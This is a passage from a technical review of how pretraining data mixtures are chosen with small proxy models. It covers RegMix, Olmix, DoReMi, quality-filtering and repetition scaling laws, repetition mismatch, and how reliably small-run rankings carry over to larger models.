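The loss on web text probably depends mostly on how much web text is in the mixture, and that amount varied widely across the test mixtures, which would help explain the high correlations. When the researchers removed Pile-CC from the training data, LightGBM's correlation on 1-million-parameter models fell from 0.985 to 0.955, which is still high. A good ranking across such a wide range is also weaker evidence about the order of the best few mixtures, where the differences are smallest.

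The two regressions sometimes point to different mixtures. In the linear fit, PhilPapers, a small collection of philosophy papers, appeared to help every other domain, but the mixture selected using LightGBM contained almost none of it.

Liu and colleagues checked rankings only in models of up to 1 billion parameters. They calculated that a comparable test at 3 billion would take 64 models trained on 50 billion tokens each. They did compare RegMix with the Pile's default mixture in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and RegMix performed better on most tasks.

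### How small a proxy can be

*REGMIX* claims that proxies with only 1 million parameters are large enough. As further support, it shows that swarms of 1-million- and 60-million-parameter models led to similar mixtures.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Olmix*. At the Allen Institute for AI, they developed their procedure for the Olmo 3 models and tested each design choice separately. In most experiments, they divided DCLM, a filtered web corpus, into 24 topics such as health, games and software development. They measured bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 benchmark tasks and averaged the results. The target models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

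Proxy and target rankings of the mixtures had a Spearman correlation above 0.89 when the proxies had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when they had 1 million. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.89 means the proxies order about 86% of pairs of mixtures correctly, and 0.73 means about 77%. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore advised against using 1-million-parameter proxies, contrary to RegMix's recommendation.

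Much of this disagreement comes from how the two groups count parameters. Liu and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table of numbers stored for each token in the vocabulary. Their "1M" proxy stores 256 numbers for each of 50,432 tokens, which adds 12.9 million parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues inspected RegMix's public code and found that, by their own method of counting, its small model had closer to 15 million parameters. Their results support using proxies of that size, whereas their own 1-million-parameter proxy stores only 16 numbers per token. The evidence against "1M" proxies therefore applies mainly to models far narrower than those RegMix used.

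Even so, the correlation of about 0.90 in *Olmix* is lower than RegMix's 0.97, even though RegMix's figure also includes the regression's errors. The most likely reason is that *Olmix* predicts an average over mathematics, code and question answering, which depends on the mixture in more ways than the web-text loss that RegMix predicts. A developer who wants a broadly capable model should probably expect a correlation closer to the *Olmix* figure.

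### Designing the swarm

Published methods have used from four to 512 proxy runs, usually with little explanation for the number. Chen, Murray and colleagues measured how many a developer needs. They used 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains and trained swarms of c × (m + 1) proxies, where m is the number of domains and c ran from 1 to 5. For each swarm, they compared the chosen mixture's score with the best that any swarm had found for the same domains. The gap depended on c but hardly on m, and was close to zero once c reached 3. The number of runs needed therefore grows linearly with the number of domains, with about 75 for 24 domains and 195 for 64.

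Each run yields a score for every task, so the same runs can be used to fit a separate regression for each task. With m domains, each regression has only about m + 1 coefficients. Earlier researchers had expected the number of runs to grow quadratically with m because a law with interactions between all domains has about m² coefficients. Training 75 proxies with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 7% of the compute for one of the 1-billion-parameter targets.

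A swarm can be dense, with some data from every domain in every run, or sparse, with many domains left out of each run. Sparse swarms led to better mixtures of the 24 web topics, while dense swarms did better when the domains were whole sources such as code, Wikipedia and scientific papers. Chen, Murray and colleagues suggest that the best mixture of topics leaves some out, such as adult content, whereas developers have already chosen the sources for their usefulness.

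The mixture on which the swarm is centred also matters. The final model reached 0.765 bits per byte when the samples were centred on the natural distribution, in which each domain's share matches its share of the available tokens. Centring them on a mixture already known to be good gave 0.763. Centring them on a deliberately bad one gave 0.797, because the regression then had few samples near the good mixtures it was meant to find.

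Which regression works best depends on the size of the swarm. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared several on mixtures held out from the fit. A version of BiMix was the most accurate with 25 runs, and a log-linear regression, which they adapted from the exponential law of Ye and colleagues, was the most accurate from 75 runs upwards. LightGBM needed more than the 118 runs available, which may explain why it did so well in *REGMIX* with 512. Chen, Murray and colleagues also noticed that Liu and colleagues had used the same mixtures to decide when to stop fitting LightGBM and to report its accuracy, so the published correlations for LightGBM may be somewhat too high.

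With 128 runs, the mixture from the log-linear regression also produced the best 1-billion-parameter model. Fitting a separate regression for each task and adding up the predictions worked better than fitting one regression to the average score (0.765 versus 0.774 bits per byte). Code and general knowledge tasks respond differently to the same change of mixture, and a single curve for the average combines these responses.

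### How a search exploits errors

A fitted surface is the true loss plus some error, so a search for its lowest point favors mixtures whose predicted loss is too low. Suppose 1,000 candidates have the same true loss and their predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest prediction will then be about 0.065 below the true loss. In practice, neighboring mixtures have similar errors, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

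The problem is worst far from the sampled mixtures. Near the samples, the proxy results keep the regression close to the truth, but elsewhere its predictions depend on the type of regression. A linear regression predicts that if a little more code helps, a lot more code helps in proportion, so an unrestricted search moves to a corner of the simplex. A tree-based regression gives every mixture beyond its last threshold the same prediction. Searching such regions more thoroughly makes the winner more likely to be a mistake.

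Chen, Murray and colleagues saw the consequence in their own experiments. With the log-linear regression, an exact solver can find the lowest point of the fitted surface. As expected, its mixture had the lowest predicted loss, but it did not produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. A penalized search did better. It minimizes

predicted loss + λ × Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is a domain's share in the candidate mixture, q_i its share in the natural distribution and λ the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two mixtures are identical and grows as they move apart. The best results came with λ = 0.05, the larger of the two values that the researchers tried, so an even stronger penalty might have helped more.

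Suppose code makes up 10% of the available data. With λ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, raising it to 20% adds a penalty of 0.002, while raising it to 50% adds 0.026. A larger change therefore needs a larger predicted improvement to justify it. Because the swarm was also centred on the natural distribution, the penalty keeps the search near mixtures that the proxy runs covered. It also limits the damage when a mixture suits the proxies better than the target, which can happen even if the regression is perfect.

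This regularization doesn't help every regression. The penalty worsened the result from 0.777 to 0.790 bits per byte with the BiMix version, and from 0.798 to 0.805 with a version of AutoScale. BiMix did best, at 0.768, with a random search over candidates drawn around the natural distribution, which also mildly favors mixtures close to the samples. RegMix averages the top 100 mixtures for a similar purpose, since their individual errors partly cancel.

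The choice of reference mixture is also a judgment. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes a penalty for moving away from equal shares rather than from the natural distribution. Staying close to the natural distribution keeps rare domains rare, so it could exclude a mixture that is good because it contains far more of a rare domain than the web does. Staying close to equal shares risks giving too much weight to small domains that contribute little.

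### Searching in rounds

A developer can check the search's suggestions instead of restricting the search. If the fitted surface overestimates performance in some region, training a few proxy models on mixtures from that region will reveal the error, and refitting with their results will correct it.

*Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) describes a procedure that refines the mixture in this way over several rounds. The configuration that Chen, Murray and colleagues list uses 112 proxy models of 350 million parameters each for 21 domains, and fits the regression with LightGBM. A model of about 1 billion parameters trained on the resulting mixture for 400 billion tokens scored 2.0% higher on average than Llama 3.2, the next-best model of similar size. This is weak evidence for the search, because the two models differ in much more than their mixtures.

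ADMIRE-BayesOpt (2025) uses Bayesian optimization to choose its runs one after another. It fits a Gaussian process, a regression that gives each mixture a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is larger for mixtures with few runs nearby. The next proxy is trained on a mixture that has a high predicted score, or one uncertain enough that its true score might be high. According to the survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues, the regression also takes model size as an input, so runs of small models can guide the choice of runs for larger ones. In the *Olmix* table, ADMIRE-BayesOpt needs 101 runs for 17 domains, with proxies of 1 million and 60 million parameters.

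A Gaussian process did worse than the log-linear regression in the *Olmix* comparison, but it was fitted to a fixed swarm, so the comparison did not test its main advantage. Further rounds of proxy runs correct only the regression's errors in predicting the proxies' results. If the proxies rank two mixtures in the wrong order, running more proxies of the same size will make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

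### Reusing an old mixture

Developers usually have to search more than once, because data teams add, remove and clean sources or divide them into topics during a project, and each change invalidates the last search. Chen, Murray and colleagues proposed freezing the ratios among the unchanged domains and treating those domains as one.

Suppose the current mixture is 60% web text, 30% code and 10% encyclopedia text, and the developer adds scientific papers. The new search sets only two shares, one for the old mixture as a block and one for the papers. If these are 80% and 20%, the full mixture is 48% web text, 24% code, 8% encyclopedia text and 20% papers. This smaller search takes much less compute because the number of proxies grows with the number of domains.

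The researchers tried this on a sequence of five changes that took a dataset from 24 domains to 64. Repeating the full search after each change took 832 proxy runs and improved the final 1-billion-parameter model's average score by 12.2% over the natural distribution. Reusing the old ratios took 216 runs, 74% fewer, and improved the score by 11.6%. With a similar number of runs, the full search improved it by only 10.8%.

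Reuse works badly when new data serves the same purpose as old data. After the team added a large code dataset, the best share for web text about software development changed sharply, while the other topics kept nearly the same ratios. Also recalculating that topic's share and the balance between sources raised the gain to 12.0%, using 272 runs. Deciding what to recalculate still takes human judgment. None of these comparisons used a model above 1 billion parameters, although the Olmo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion.

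### Adjusting weights within one proxy run

An older approach uses one or two proxies whose mixture changes as they train, instead of a swarm. The most influential example is *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), which first trained a small reference model on a default mixture. It then trained a proxy of the same size and repeatedly compared its loss on each domain with the reference model's. The difference, called the excess loss, estimates how much the proxy can still improve on that domain. Raw loss would be a poor guide because some text is hard to predict however long a model trains on it.

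The proxy's training follows a minimax objective:

min over θ, max over α, of Σ α_i (ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i,ref)

Here θ is the proxy's parameters, α_i is the weight of domain i, and the bracket is that domain's excess loss. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss, so the objective is to minimize that loss. In practice, the algorithm changes the weights gradually. At each step, it multiplies each α_i by exp(ηλ_i), where λ_i is the excess loss with negative values set to zero and η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and mixes in a tiny equal share for every domain.

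With three domains at equal weights, η = 1 and excess losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, one step changes the weights to about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The proxy then updates its parameters, with each domain's influence scaled by its weight. The final mixture is the average of the weights over the run.

Xie and colleagues used two 280-million-parameter models to set the mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute used to train the large one. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of the same model trained on the default mixture, and it reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was lower on all 22 domains, including those whose share of the mixture had been reduced.

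The result depended heavily on the size of the proxy, however. With a 280-million-parameter proxy, DoReMi raised Pile-CC from 11% to 61% of the mixture. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, it favored OpenWebText, another web collection, and left Pile-CC below 20%, according to Liu and colleagues. Xie and colleagues suggest that several mixtures may be good, while Liu and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the procedure is unstable. On a second dataset, with only a few domains, the first round of DoReMi did no better than equal shares. A second round, which used the first round's mixture for the reference model, did as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the benchmark tasks themselves.

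In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues compared DoReMi and three other methods, including the exponential mixing law, with sampling equally from every domain. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of SlimPajama domains. Each of the four methods did worse than equal sampling on at least one combination, by as much as 6.9 points of perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token). DoReMi fell short partly because its update rule implicitly assumes that training on a domain lowers the loss only on that domain. *Aioli*'s own method beat equal sampling on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points on average.

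Equal shares are a sensible choice for the two or three curated domains that most of these experiments used, but they would be a strange one for 64 domains of very different size and quality. The finding still leaves a gap in the evidence for swarms, because neither *REGMIX* nor *Olmix* reports a comparison with equal shares. *REGMIX* compares its mixture with the Pile's default, and *Olmix* compares its own with the natural distribution, so some of their gains may come from weak baselines.

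### Mixtures that change during training

DoReMi and RegMix both produce a single fixed mixture, but the best mixture can change with longer training. Chen, Miao and colleagues note that predictable text such as code and mathematics speeds up learning when the data budget is small, while varied web text matters more as the budget grows. If so, mixtures chosen from many short proxy runs will tend to contain too much code and mathematics for a long run.

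*REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends RegMix to mixtures that change during training. It uses the losses recorded throughout each proxy run, including measurements that RegMix discards. A regression predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the training step, the mixture and the current loss. At each of five switch points, a search picks the mixture with the lowest predicted next loss. An offline version plans the whole schedule before the large run starts. An online version uses the large model's measured loss at each switch, multiplied by about 1.4 to make it comparable with the losses of the proxy models, which are a thousand times smaller.

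On the same 1-billion-parameter target as in *REGMIX*, the fixed mixture from 512 proxies averaged 47.4% over 13 tasks. The changing mixtures averaged 47.9% offline and 48.2% online with only 128 proxies, and 48.1% and 48.4% with 512. Enlarging the proxies from 1 million to 120 million parameters, using RegMix's counting method, changed the average by at most 0.05 points.

The gains are small, but all 26 variants that Zhao and colleagues tried beat the fixed mixture. The method has two weaknesses in principle. It picks the mixture that lowers the loss soonest, which may not give the lowest final loss. Also, each proxy model trained on a single mixture throughout, so the regression was fitted without data on what happens when a model switches mixtures.

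## Quality filtering and repetition when good data is scarce

A long training run can exhaust a small domain and then have to repeat it. The searches in the previous section mostly ignore this limit. Quality filtering can also make repetition necessary. A filter scores each document, usually with a small classifier, and the developer discards those below some threshold. (A later section covers filtering out hazardous topics.) A stricter threshold raises the average quality of the remaining text but leaves less of it.

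The best threshold therefore depends on how long the run is. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that the DCLM-Baseline dataset keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens. A run as long as Llama 3's, with 15.6 trillion tokens, would pass over them about four times. If the developer kept only the best tenth of DCLM-Baseline, the run would need 41 passes. A proxy trained on 20 billion tokens would not repeat any data under either filter, so it would probably favor the stricter one even if 41 passes badly hurt the target model's performance.

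### A scaling law for filters

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) expressed this trade-off as a formula. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with their captions, rather than language models.

They began with an ordinary scaling law, y = a × n^b + d, where y is the model's error after n training samples and d is the error that no amount of data removes. The exponent b is negative and measures how useful a pool of data is. Each new sample removes a fraction of about |b|/n of the remaining error. Goyal and colleagues assumed that this usefulness decays exponentially with repetition, so that on pass k the exponent is

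b_k = b × (1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

Here τ is the half-life, the number of repeats after which a sample is half as useful as it was when new. Multiplying the effects of successive passes gives the error after k of them:

y_k = a × n_1^b_1 × (n_2/n_1)^b_2 × … × (n_k/n_(k−1))^b_k + d

where n_j is the total number of samples seen by the end of pass j.

Goyal and colleagues ranked image-caption pairs by quality and fitted the law to each tenth of the data. The exponent ranged from −0.18 for the best tenth to −0.10 for the fourth-best. With an illustrative half-life of 4.5 passes, the best tenth's exponent weakens to −0.097 on the fifth pass, so a new sample from the fourth-best tenth is then slightly more useful than a repeated one from the best tenth. Goyal and colleagues found that this switch happened at about the same point, after the fourth pass.

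To predict the result of combining p pools of equal size, they averaged the exponents:

b_k = (1/p) × Σ b_i × (1/2)^((k−1)/(pτ_i))

The average exponent follows from taking samples from the pools in turn. A sample from pool 1 multiplies the remaining error by (1 + 1/n)^b_1, and one from pool 2 multiplies it by about (1 + 1/n)^b_2. Together they have nearly the same effect as two samples with the exponent (b_1 + b_2)/2.

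The formula also makes each half-life p times longer because CLIP training compares each picture with the captions of other pictures. Doubling the pool therefore quadruples the number of possible pairs, and a repeated picture is compared with new captions. Language-model training doesn't involve these comparisons, so this part of the law may not apply to text.

In their main experiments, Goyal and colleagues started from 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter that keeps about 10% of them raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5% when training covered 128 million samples. Beyond 450 million samples, the unfiltered data gave higher accuracy. At that point, the run on filtered data had used each pair about 35 times.

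They fitted the law to four separate pools, each 10% of the data, and predicted the results of combining them without training on any combination. They predicted that the best 10% alone would give the best results for runs of up to 100 million samples, the best 20% for runs of 100 million to 350 million, and the best 30% for longer runs. They then trained models on the combinations, and the results broadly matched the predictions. But they did not know whether the fitted exponents and half-lives would hold for a pool 100 times larger, which a developer who fits the law to a small sample needs to know.

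### Tests on language models

Later experiments on text confirm that the best filter can become less strict as compute grows, but they support different explanations. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark tasks and compares training on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. The top 3% gave the highest accuracy at small budgets, and progressively lighter filters overtook it as compute grew. No run repeated its data, so repetition cannot explain the change. The shift was much more gradual when model size stayed fixed and only the number of tokens grew, which suggests that larger models learn more from noisy text.

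*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar runs across several model sizes and training lengths, and finds no clear trend in the best threshold after accounting for noise. It attributes the disagreement to extrapolation in the other study. The two studies also ranked documents differently, one by closeness to the benchmarks and the other with a quality classifier. The evidence that filters should loosen even when no data is repeated is therefore mixed.

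Heavy repetition makes the effect much clearer. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes for many passes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, then measured the loss on three cleaner datasets. At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the highest loss. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. For models with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample still gave a higher loss than four of the five filtered versions after 100 billion training tokens.

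This result partly reflects extreme repetition. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens would pass over them nearly 800 times, compared with only 16 times for the whole sample. The comparison also only covered training on the filtered text alone or on the whole sample. A mixture that used everything but gave the filtered text extra weight might have beaten both.

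Mohri and colleagues varied the size of the sample and extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion tokens. They predicted that unfiltered data would beat data passed through RefinedWeb's moderately strict filter from about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is roughly 26,000 times the compute used for Llama 3, so the result gives today's developers little reason to stop filtering. The study is more relevant to the use of small proxy models. Adding web documents with their words in random order increased the loss of a 15-million-parameter model, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most amounts of such text than without it. A developer who relied on the smaller model would have ranked these datasets incorrectly for the larger one.

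*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of quality from that of repetition. The researchers mixed high-scoring documents with unfiltered web text in models of about 100 million parameters. At first, documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles of quality gave the best results. After about 5 billion training tokens, the larger set between the 90th and 99th percentiles did better. With five times as much data in every set, this switch happened at about 14 billion tokens, and with ten times as much it did not happen within 30 billion. When the researchers cut all the sets to the same size, stricter filtering always gave better results. So at a fixed model size, repetition explains why the best filter became less strict as training went on.

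Small samples favor strict filters for a related reason. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) describes choosing how often to repeat each document according to its quality. When the researchers reduced trillions of tokens to billions, the best strategy was to use only the highest-scoring documents, once each, because there were enough of them to fill the budget. Most small proxy runs also have enough good documents to do this, but a long target run may not.

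### What a repeated token is worth

The common advice that up to four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as new data comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 language models with up to 8.7 billion parameters and compared runs of equal length on datasets of different sizes. Their largest model made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion.

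They replaced D in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. As R grows, D′ levels off at about 16 times U.

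| Passes over the data | Equivalent passes over new data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues treated parameters much like repeated data, because adding parameters to a model that is already large for its data also brings diminishing returns. The returns from adding parameters fell faster than the returns from repeating data, so they recommended spending most extra compute on more passes over the data. In a test with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters and more passes reached a lower loss than the model that the original scaling law recommended.

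The formula cannot represent harm from repetition, because D′ never falls. Some runs did get worse partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss, for example after 44 passes. It also assumes that a run repeats all its data equally often, which is rarely true of a mixture.

### Scarce data inside a mixture

A developer with a little German text and plenty of English repeats only the German. Sedova and colleagues studied this case in more than 2,000 runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In most experiments the scarce data was German, French or Swahili web text, but they also used mathematics, Wikipedia and scientific papers. The number of passes over the scarce data is

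r = hD/U

where h is its share of the mixture, D is the total number of training tokens and U is the number of distinct scarce tokens.

The loss on German fell, then rose once r became too high. The best number of passes grew with training length and reached 15 to 20, well above the rule of four. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the English text, which supplies new tokens throughout and delays overfitting.

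Part of the difference, though, comes from the researchers asking different questions. Muennighoff and colleagues asked how long repeated tokens remain almost as good as new ones, while Sedova and colleagues asked how many passes give the lowest German loss when no more German exists. Repeating a text can be the best option available long after it has become worse than new text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found meaningful gains from further passes up to about the sixteenth.

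Larger models overfitted after fewer passes over the scarce German data, but at every training budget they still reached lower German loss than smaller models when each model used its own best German share. "Best" here refers only to German loss, and the models' scores on English benchmarks fell as the German share rose.

The researchers summarized the results in a new law:

L = E + C/N^β + B × N^δ/D_eff^α + γh

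D_eff = (1 − h)D + wU × [1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))]

The second line adds up the useful data. English contributes (1 − h)D tokens, all of them new. The German part has the same form as Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, with r₁ in place of R*, and w is the value of a German token relative to an English one. In the first line, N^δ makes a shortage of data raise the loss more for larger models, and γh penalizes large German shares. At a fixed share, D_eff can only grow as training continues, so this law cannot reproduce the rise in loss from overfitting either. It can still identify a best share for a given length of training.

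Sedova and colleagues fitted the law, without the terms for model size, to the first half of each training run and predicted the second half. They compared it with adapted versions of three earlier formulas. The table shows R², the fraction of the variance in loss that each formula explains, with extra weight on runs with high repetition. A negative R² means that the formula predicted worse than always guessing the average. The last column shows the percentage of training tokens wasted by using the recommended share. For example, 26% means that the best share would have reached the same loss with 26% fewer tokens.

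| Formula | R², German | R², mathematics | R², quality-filtered text | Median waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 26% |
| Mixing law that ignores repetition | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 88% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.55 | −0.64 | 31% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | −40.7 | −0.49 | −2.19 | 47% |

The formula that ignores repetition led to the worst choices by far, even though it predicted loss fairly well on two of the three datasets. Goyal and colleagues' formula predicted loss less accurately but wasted only slightly more tokens than the new law. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicted loss poorly because it does not distinguish the scarce source from the plentiful one.

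Extrapolating to larger models was harder. When the researchers fitted the full law to the smaller models and used it to choose a share for the largest one, the waste was 24% for mathematics but 58% for German. For French and Swahili, it recommended shares outside the range they had tested. The law therefore seems more useful for extending a run at a known model size than for choosing the mixture of a much larger model.

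Real mixtures contain several scarce sources, and *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best repetition count differs substantially between high-quality domains. In one test with two scarce sources, Sedova and colleagues set the number of passes separately, at 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for a larger set of scientific papers. This beat the best mixture in which the two sources' shares were proportional to their sizes. The exact number of passes mattered little, since a wide range of values wasted no more than 10% of the compute.

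### Repetition mismatch

The formula r = hD/U shows why a short proxy run can lead a developer to choose the wrong mixture. Suppose a developer has 120 million tokens of good text and plans a run of 10 billion tokens. If good text makes up 10% of the mixture, the run uses a billion tokens of it, or 8.3 passes. A proxy with a sixteenth of the tokens and the same mixture uses 62.5 million tokens of good text, or 0.52 passes. The proxy never repeats a document, so it cannot be used to measure the harm from repetition. Even if the mixture were all good text, the proxy would make only 5.2 passes, while the target run would make 83. Choosing the share of good text from proxy runs will therefore tend to give one that is much too high for the target.

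The correction, which Reflection used for Beam's code, is to reduce the supply of good text by the same factor as the training run. With a random sixteenth of the good text, or 7.5 million tokens, the proxy makes 62.5/7.5 = 8.3 passes, like the target. This works for any share, because dividing both D and U by the same number leaves hD/U unchanged. The developers of another model, MiniMax-01, used the procedure before Reflection did. A cap on repetition, like the one in *Olmix*, rules out mixtures that would repeat a source too often but does not measure the effect of repetition below the cap.

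Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how much the correction helps. They mixed web text with one of two small, high-quality sources, either 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles (WikiText) or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts (PubMed). They used five model sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, and a target run of about 3.8 billion tokens. Each proxy had the same number of parameters as its target and differed only in training length, which ranged from a sixteenth to half of the full run. At each length, they varied the high-quality source's share of the mixture in steps of five percentage points and recorded which share gave the lowest loss on that source. They did this once with all the high-quality text available and once with that text cut in proportion to the training length.

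The best shares for the 1.17-billion-parameter model with WikiText were as follows. The number of passes is calculated from each share and the size of the dataset.

| Training tokens | Best share, all good text available | Passes | Best share, good text cut to match | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% | 4.8 |
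| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 3.74 billion (target) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% | 4.8 |

A developer who ran only the shortest experiments would choose 100% WikiText without the correction and 5% with it. The best share was 15%, so the errors were 85 and 10 percentage points. With PubMed, they were 70 and 15 points.

The correction's advantage disappears if the developer can also run a second, longer set of proxies and fit a trend. Without the correction, the best number of passes rose from 2.0 to 2.8, a factor of 1.4, when the training length doubled. The target is four doublings from the shortest run, so the trend predicts 2.0 × 1.4⁴ = 7.7 passes, or a share of 24%. This is 0.09 from the best share, about as accurate as the corrected method. With three or four lengths, the uncorrected trend was more accurate than the corrected method at this model size. The correction is most useful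 when the developer can run only the shortest proxies, which each use 6% of the target's tokens. One run at each of the two lengths uses 19% in total.

At 30 million parameters, the correction raised the prediction error from 0.25 to 0.55. The best mixture for this model was 75% WikiText, so the full run went through WikiText 24 times. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sixteenth of WikiText contains too little distinct text for a model whose best mixture uses so much of it. For the larger models, too, the mixtures predicted from the shortest corrected runs always contained too little good text.

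When the mixture included both high-quality sources, one short set of corrected runs did not identify the best mixture, even for a larger model. At 757 million parameters, the recommended mixture gave a loss of 2.85, compared with 2.77 for the best one. Adding runs of a second length led to the best mixture. Nearly all the results come from single runs, but repeating ten of the configurations with different random seeds changed the loss by less than 0.01.

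### How much of the drift repetition explains

Zhou and colleagues call repetition mismatch a primary reason mixtures chosen in small experiments fail at larger scale. Their results on training length mostly support this. In the 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best WikiText share fell by 85 percentage points between the shortest run and the target, but rose by 10 when repetition was matched. In the 124-million-parameter model, matching changed a 65-point fall to a 20-point rise. Matching made the drift larger only in the 30-million-parameter model.

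It does not remove the drift with model size. In the full-length runs, the best WikiText share was 75% at 30 million parameters, 35% at 124 million, 20% at 345 million and 15% for the two largest models. All five models had the same data and the same number of training tokens, so a given share meant the same number of passes over WikiText in each. A developer who used the smallest model to choose a mixture for the largest would still include far too much WikiText. The shift seems to level off above a few hundred million parameters, at least up to 1.17 billion.

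Repetition cannot explain why the mixture rankings in Ye and colleagues' experiments changed with model size, because all their models trained for the same number of steps. Limited capacity, as in Dai and Zheng's theory, is a more likely cause. The effects of repetition and limited capacity are easy to confuse when a developer increases model size and training length together. Neither the joint mixing law nor AutoScale takes how often each source is repeated as an input, so a developer who fits either one to runs with scarce data may mistake the effects of repetition for effects of scale.

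Sedova and colleagues' German experiments show how large this confusion can be. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so these shares correspond to about 19 and 20 passes over the German text. Larger models do best with fewer passes at a given training length, but longer training raises the best number, and here the two effects roughly cancelled. Keeping the small model's share would have meant about 100 passes for the larger model. Keeping the number of passes would have worked much better, although this comparison covers only a fivefold increase in model size.

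A proxy run that is shorter than the target run but has the same mixture and number of passes over the data must use fewer distinct documents. This matters little when each document adds a small, similar improvement to the loss. It matters much more for a skill that a model learns only after seeing enough different examples, because the smaller dataset may contain too few of them.

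## How often small-run rankings hold in larger models

Matching repetition removes one cause of misranked recipes, but small runs can still misrank them for other reasons. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to train many recipes at the target size too, including those a developer would have rejected. Few groups can afford this, and those that have done it used targets far smaller than a frontier model.

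### Comparing two rankings

Strict rank invariance fails if even one pair of recipes swaps places, but developers don't need the rankings to match exactly. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe RegMix as assuming only that larger models mostly preserve the ranking, which doesn't specify how much disagreement is acceptable.

The invented example below ranks five recipes by their accuracy in a large model and shows the ranks that three different proxies gave them.

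| Recipe | Target accuracy | Target rank | Rank, proxy X | Rank, proxy Y | Rank, proxy Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.0% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 51.5% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 49.0% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 46.0% | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 43.0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a recipe's two ranks and n is the number of recipes. Proxy X misplaces four recipes by one rank each, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For Y and Z, Σd² is 6 and the correlation is 0.7.

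Decision accuracy is the share of recipe pairs that a proxy ranks in the correct order. Five recipes form ten pairs, and each proxy gets two wrong: A–B and C–D for X, A–C and B–C for Y, and C–E and D–E for Z. All three therefore have a decision accuracy of 80%, while guessing would average 50%.

A developer who trains only the top-ranked recipe would choose B with proxy X, C with Y and A with Z. The regret, or the gap between the best recipe's target score and the chosen one's, is 0.5 points for X, 3 points for Y and zero for Z. Y and Z have the same correlation and decision accuracy despite the 3-point difference in regret.

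### The DataDecide experiment

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of whether small-run rankings hold in larger models. The researchers trained 1,050 models, using 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. A seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The training length was set at 100 tokens per parameter for every size, about five times the compute-optimal ratio. The researchers stopped some repeat runs of smaller models early, but finished all 75 runs at the largest size. The experiments took about 820,000 GPU hours.

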